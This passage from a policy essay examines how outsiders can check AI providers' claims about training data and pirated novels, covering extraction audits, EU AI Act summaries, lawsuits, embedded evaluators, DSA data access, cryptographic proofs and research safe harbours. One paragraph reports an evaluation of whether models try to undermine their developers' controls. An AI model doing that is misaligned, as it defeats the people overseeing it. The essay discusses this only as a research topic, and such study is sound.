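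The most useful public file would have one row for each of the 20,000 prompts, with the edition and page, the number of words in the prompt, the number of tries, and the length of the longest match, including zeros for failures. Anyone who owns the book could rebuild the prompt from the page reference, so the team wouldn't have to publish the opening lines either. The team could add the hashes, its code and the results for a few novels published after the model was trained. If it drew the three excerpts at random from the matches, they would be more representative than the three most striking ones.

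With this approach the team publishes 111 words of recovered text instead of 148,000. Once the provider has withdrawn the model, readers can still check the arithmetic and find each passage in the novel, but they have to either trust the reviewers who saw the answers or apply for access to the archive.

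## What outsiders can verify about training-data claims

An extraction audit can contradict a training-data claim only if the claim is specific, and many aren't. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from CRFM, a research centre at Stanford University, quotes OpenAI's account of the data behind its o3 and o4-mini models, which mentions public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users and human trainers. CRFM gave this account a score of 0 for explaining how OpenAI acquired the data. Even if the university team recovered all 100 novels from those models, the result would not contradict the account, because a novel on a pirate website is also publicly available on the internet.

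### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rights reservations. Providers don't have to publish this policy, but Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training.

Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), providers divide their data into public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. They also explain how they respected rights reservations and removed illegal content. According to Pinsent Masons, they must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content supplied, or for small companies the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A novelist's own website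 is unlikely to be listed.

Pirated collections can also go unnamed. A provider has to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3%, by size, of all the public datasets of that type the provider used. If a provider's public text datasets total 10 terabytes, the threshold is 300 gigabytes. Books3 is about 100 gigabytes, so the provider could train on all of it and mention it only in a general description of smaller datasets.

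The duty to publish a summary took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. All four commercial models that Ahmed and colleagues tested have the later deadline. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Industry had asked for more time, but the agreement behind the amendment kept the timetable for Article 53, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*.

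### What providers have disclosed

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) graded 38 public training-data summaries when enforcement began in August 2026. They averaged about a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template calls for them.

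Anthropic publishes separate training-data summaries for models in the same family, so readers can compare them, whereas Google covers a whole family in one document. But Anthropic's summaries use phrases such as "some data was collected up to" a given date, and AIAL found no information in them about scraped domains. Readers therefore can't tell from the summaries whether Anthropic scraped Reddit, which is the subject of Reddit's lawsuit against the company.

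Small additions would make the summaries much easier to check. Most providers say they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but not which version. Each version covers a known period, so a publisher could look up whether its pages were in it. Some providers, including Mistral, also leave out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need to find or block them.

California's AB 2013 requires some of the same disclosures. Developers must post a summary of their datasets' sources or owners, the number and types of data points, when they collected the data, and whether they bought or licensed it. They must also say whether the data includes copyrighted material. For a large language model the answer is almost certainly yes, so a novelist learns very little from it. The law has no penalty of its own, but Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in December 2025, arguing that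 it forces developers to give up trade secrets.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, contains more specific promises. Companies that sign its copyright chapter agree to follow robots.txt, not bypass paywalls, avoid crawling recognised piracy sites, and give rightholders a contact for complaints. An auditor can at least try to catch a company breaking these promises.

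### Testing three claims

Extraction may contradict a provider's claim that it used no pirated books, that it respects opt-outs, or that it didn't use a certain publisher's website. It can't confirm any of these claims, because failing to extract a text doesn't show that the text was absent from the training data.

Recovering a novel isn't enough to verify the claim about pirated books. Anthropic has both scanned printed books it bought and downloaded pirated ones, so a match could come from either. The auditor needs text found only in the pirated file, such as a scanning error or an uploader's note. "Mum" in *Harry Potter* wouldn't be enough, because the legitimate British edition also uses it. If the model repeats unusual errors from several chapters, the provider will struggle to explain them as quotations on an ordinary web page.

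Extraction also can't reveal pirated books that a company downloaded but never used for training. The public learned about Anthropic's pirated library through a lawsuit.

To test whether a provider respects opt-outs, an auditor has to know when and where the provider collected the text. A match with an old article proves little if the publisher opted out later or if another website carried the same text. A publisher can avoid both problems by planting a mark on a new page, blocking AI crawlers from that page, and publishing the mark nowhere else.

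Li and colleagues' method for fine-tuned models also guards against cheating by the publisher. A trusted organisation supplies a set of possible marks, and the publisher chooses one at random and records the choice in a form that nobody can alter. The unused marks serve as comparisons, like the undrawn numbers in Zhang and colleagues' method. The invisible marks survived six standard systems for cleaning training data, but a model may not memorize a single marked page during its initial training.

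Even a clear positive result doesn't show that the provider's own crawler ignored the opt-out, because someone else may have copied the page into a dataset that the provider later acquired. The provider would still have to explain why its copyright policy didn't keep the page out of the training data.

The claim about the publisher's website could mean that the provider didn't train on the publisher's articles, or only that its crawler never visited the site. News articles often appear on several websites, so a match between the model's output and an article usually contradicts only the first meaning. Text that appears only on the publisher's site, such as on a subscriber-only page, is better evidence that the crawler visited. The publisher's server logs are more useful than extraction for checking this, as long as the crawler identifies itself.

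| Claim | Evidence that would contradict it | The provider's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| "We used no pirated books" | Several errors found only in a pirated file | Another web page quoted that file |
| "We respect opt-outs" | A mark from a page that always had an opt-out | A third party collected the page |
| "We didn't use this publisher's site" | Long passages found only on that site | Someone had copied them elsewhere |

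### Complaining to the AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can seek information beyond a published summary. Gao (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that on 2 August 2026 the office gained powers to demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, order corrections and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

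Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received requests, with copyright among the subjects.

Under the AI Act's recitals, the Office should check that providers meet their duties without assessing the training data work by work. These powers therefore don't make it an auditor of memorization, and a novelist who asks it whether *Sandman Slim* was in the data is unlikely to get an answer.

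But anyone can complain to the Office, and an audit could provide the evidence. If a team recovers marked pages from a site that always had an opt-out, that suggests the provider's policy isn't working, which is the Office's concern even if an individual novel isn't. Gao also describes a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. An employee who has seen the list of training files may know what an auditor could only estimate with thousands of prompts.

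A panel of independent scientists advises the Office and can send it a "qualified alert", but only about a model that poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. It would be hard to argue that a model meets either condition because it memorized a novel. The Office must also protect trade secrets, so it may learn what was in the training data but not be free to tell the complainant.

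### Inspecting training data in a lawsuit

A court can give the people suing a provider much deeper access. In *New York Times v OpenAI*, OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers and experts search its training data on two virtual machines in 2024. That November, after they had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI engineers erased their results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not the file names and folder structure. The newspaper said that without these it couldn't use the recovered files to show where its articles had been used, but that it had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate.

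Authors suing OpenAI in San Francisco agreed to inspect the training data only in a secure room, on a computer without internet access, after signing a confidentiality agreement.

Litigants can also get internal messages, which are often the best evidence of where books came from. In November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over communications about why it had deleted two datasets of pirated books, information that extraction could not have recovered.

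But inspection is slow and expensive, and the university team has no right to take part. Protective orders usually keep the results confidential, so the public learns only what the parties file openly or the judge includes in a ruling. If the parties settle before then, the public may never learn the rest.

### Evaluators working inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that the company has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that the six researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say whether it considers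 the redactions justified.

This access could allow a search of the training data, but METR's task is to assess risks and safety practices. Anthropic gives training information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. Its lawyers' advice about pirated books would also be privileged.

METR freely published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was to protect confidential information that could help its competitors. A company could easily give the same reason for withholding its list of training books.

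In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Access under these agreements can include training data, according to the announcement as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But the first assessments concern safeguards and alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend).

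According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a six-person Apollo team will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. The team will receive training data relevant to that question, which is quite different from information about which novels OpenAI used.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant any further access. It can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, but Transluce may say publicly if the redactions affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted version.

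Some researchers say OpenAI promised more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Their terms are already less restrictive than the ones METR (2026) worked under when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

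An evaluator with access to the training files could search them for a few sentences from *Sandman Slim* and find out in an afternoon whether the book's text is there, a question that 20,000 prompts to the model might not settle. None of the announced assessments includes such a search. A provider that novelists are suing has a reason not to offer one, since a match could help the novelists' case.

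### Does the Digital Services Act reach model providers?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers access to data from the largest online platforms and search engines in the EU. It doesn't cover AI providers as such, but it now covers OpenAI through ChatGPT's search function. The European Commission announced this on 31 August 2026 in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

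Article 40(4) lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data to study systemic risks. They must belong to a research organisation as the CDSM Directive defines it, so a university team could apply but a newspaper couldn't. They must also publish their results free of charge.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the risk assessment the DSA requires extends to training data, because that data affects the quality and reliability of ChatGPT's answers to millions of people. An auditor could add that the DSA counts unauthorised use of copyrighted works as illegal content. OpenAI could reply that the DSA covers content its service spreads, not material it copied years earlier, and could ask the regulator to narrow the request to protect trade secrets.

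A request for figures on how often ChatGPT outputs long passages from books would be easier to justify. Extraction studies can't supply those figures.

Article 40(12) covers a wider group of researchers, including those at non-profits, but only for data that is publicly accessible on the service. It is unclear whether such data includes an answer to a private prompt. If it does, OpenAI's ban on automated collection could be hard to enforce against these researchers. The Commission fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025, partly because its terms prohibited researchers from collecting public data.

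### Cryptographic proof of training data

A cryptographic proof could confirm that a text was absent from the training data, which extraction can't do. Before training, the provider would calculate a hash of every document, sort the hashes, and publish a single code that commits it to the whole list. It would then prove that training on those documents, and no others, produced the model. To show that a novel wasn't among them, it would prove that two hashes are adjacent in the list and that the novel's hash would fall between them.

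In a zero-knowledge proof, the person checking learns that a statement is true and nothing else. The provider could therefore keep its list of documents secret, which would answer the usual trade-secret objection.

Linking the documents to the finished model is the hard part. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Llama 3.1 70B has about 7,000 times as many parameters, and training takes many steps. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a method that needs less computation in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The provider gives a verifier its data, its code and copies of the model saved during training, and the verifier reruns parts of the training. The provider therefore has to trust the verifier with its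 data.

Hashes also leave a loophole, since a provider could truthfully prove that one file of *Beloved* was absent from its training data while training on another with a different title page. To close it, the provider would need to commit to every short passage instead of to whole documents, and even that wouldn't reveal a paraphrase. The proof also can't show where a file came from, because a pirated copy and a lawful scan may contain identical text. The method could therefore support the claim that a model wasn't trained on a novel's wording, but not that a company used no pirated books.

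| Route | Who gets access | What they can examine | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction audit | Anyone with an account | The model's answers | Findings and short excerpts |
| AI Act complaint | The AI Office | Documents and, if necessary, the model | Decisions without trade secrets |
| Lawsuit | The parties' lawyers and experts | Training data and internal messages | Whatever the court doesn't seal |
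| Embedded assessment | Evaluators the provider accepts | Material within the agreed scope | Reports, after any redactions |
| DSA request | Vetted researchers | Data on ChatGPT's systemic risks | Results without confidential data |
| Cryptographic proof | Potentially anyone | Proof of a statement about the data | The whole proof |

### Safe harbours for researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to researchers who test their models in good faith and follow their rules for reporting problems. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them for this testing, and the technical safe harbour is a promise not to close their accounts for it. Independent reviewers could help decide who qualifies for the technical safe harbour. That promise matters most to someone like Ben, the auditor who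 continued after the provider had closed his account.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for notifying every company that a flaw affects. The shared system would suit memorization, because several models may have memorized the same novel. In January 2026 HackerOne published a safe harbour that companies can adopt for good-faith AI research.

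Providers can reasonably object that someone looking for free books, or for other people's personal data, would also claim to be a researcher. A safe harbour could require auditors to describe their method in advance, limit their traffic, store the model's answers securely and delete personal details. A dishonest user is unlikely to accept those conditions. Providers may also want to exclude tests commissioned by law firms.

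A safe harbour should explicitly mention training data and copyright, because a company could otherwise argue that it covers only security and safety. It would also bind only the companies that adopt it, not novelists who hold copyrights.

### Presuming that a provider used a work

A novelist who sues an AI company currently has to prove, in general, that the company copied the novel. Under a rebuttable presumption of use, a court would assume the company had copied it once certain conditions were met, unless the company showed otherwise. The company could still argue that its use was lawful, for example because it had a licence or an exception applied.

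French senators introduced a bill in December 2025 that would presume a provider used a work when something about an AI system's development, deployment or output makes that use plausible. An extraction match is an obvious example. The Senate passed the bill in April 2026 and sent it to the National Assembly. In March 2026 the European Parliament also called for a rebuttable presumption where providers don't meet their transparency duties, but its resolution doesn't change the law.

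In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded, Biga (2026) describes a presumption as a major barrier to getting training data. Biga prefers the EU's opt-out system, which lets AI companies operate without one, and argues that creators keep their rights over what a model outputs. Those rights give little protection to an author like Richard Kadrey, because Llama outputs almost none of *Sandman Slim* even though Meta used it for training.

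A more practical objection to a presumption is that companies would have to prove that a work was not in their training data. They are better placed to do so than anyone else, since they can search their own files for a named novel. The search works only if they kept the files, which a presumption would give them a good reason to do. To protect trade secrets, a court could appoint an expert to run the search and report only whether the novel was there.

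A positive membership inference test shouldn't be enough to trigger the presumption, because such tests can often be wrong. A match of several hundred words, with web search switched off, would be a much fairer threshold.

Under such a presumption, extracting one long passage would shift the burden of proof to the provider, so auditors would have less reason to recover most of a book. But the presumption would mainly help rightholders in court, and it wouldn't by itself permit the copying that an audit involves.

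### An exception written for audits

Lawmakers could permit that copying directly. The mandatory research exception that Creative Commons has requested comes close, but its wording would have to deal with problems that are specific to chatbots:

- **Who may use it.** It should cover journalists and non-profits as well as universities, because an opt-out can otherwise prevent them from checking whether a company respected it.
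- **Which copies it covers.** Auditors need to scan books, put short extracts in prompts, save the answers and show them to reviewers.
- **Where the text came from.** Auditors should be able to save an answer even if the model's own copy turns out to be infringing.
- **Whom it binds.** It should override a ban on extraction by a company that doesn't own the books, not just one by their publisher.

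The exception could apply only to copies auditors need to test a model, limit how much text they publish, and require them to buy or borrow the books lawfully. These limits would address an objection rightholders might raise, that the exception would give anyone an excuse to copy novels. They would also give the exception a good chance of passing the three-step test, since the copies would serve a definite purpose and wouldn't replace sales.

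Lawmakers could write the exception to stop providers from suing auditors, or closing their accounts, merely for asking a model to continue a passage, while leaving filters and reasonable traffic limits in place. Providers would have a stronger objection if the exception forced them to switch off filters that also protect private data. With filters on, auditors would miss any blocked text, so they would have to report refusals separately from failed matches.
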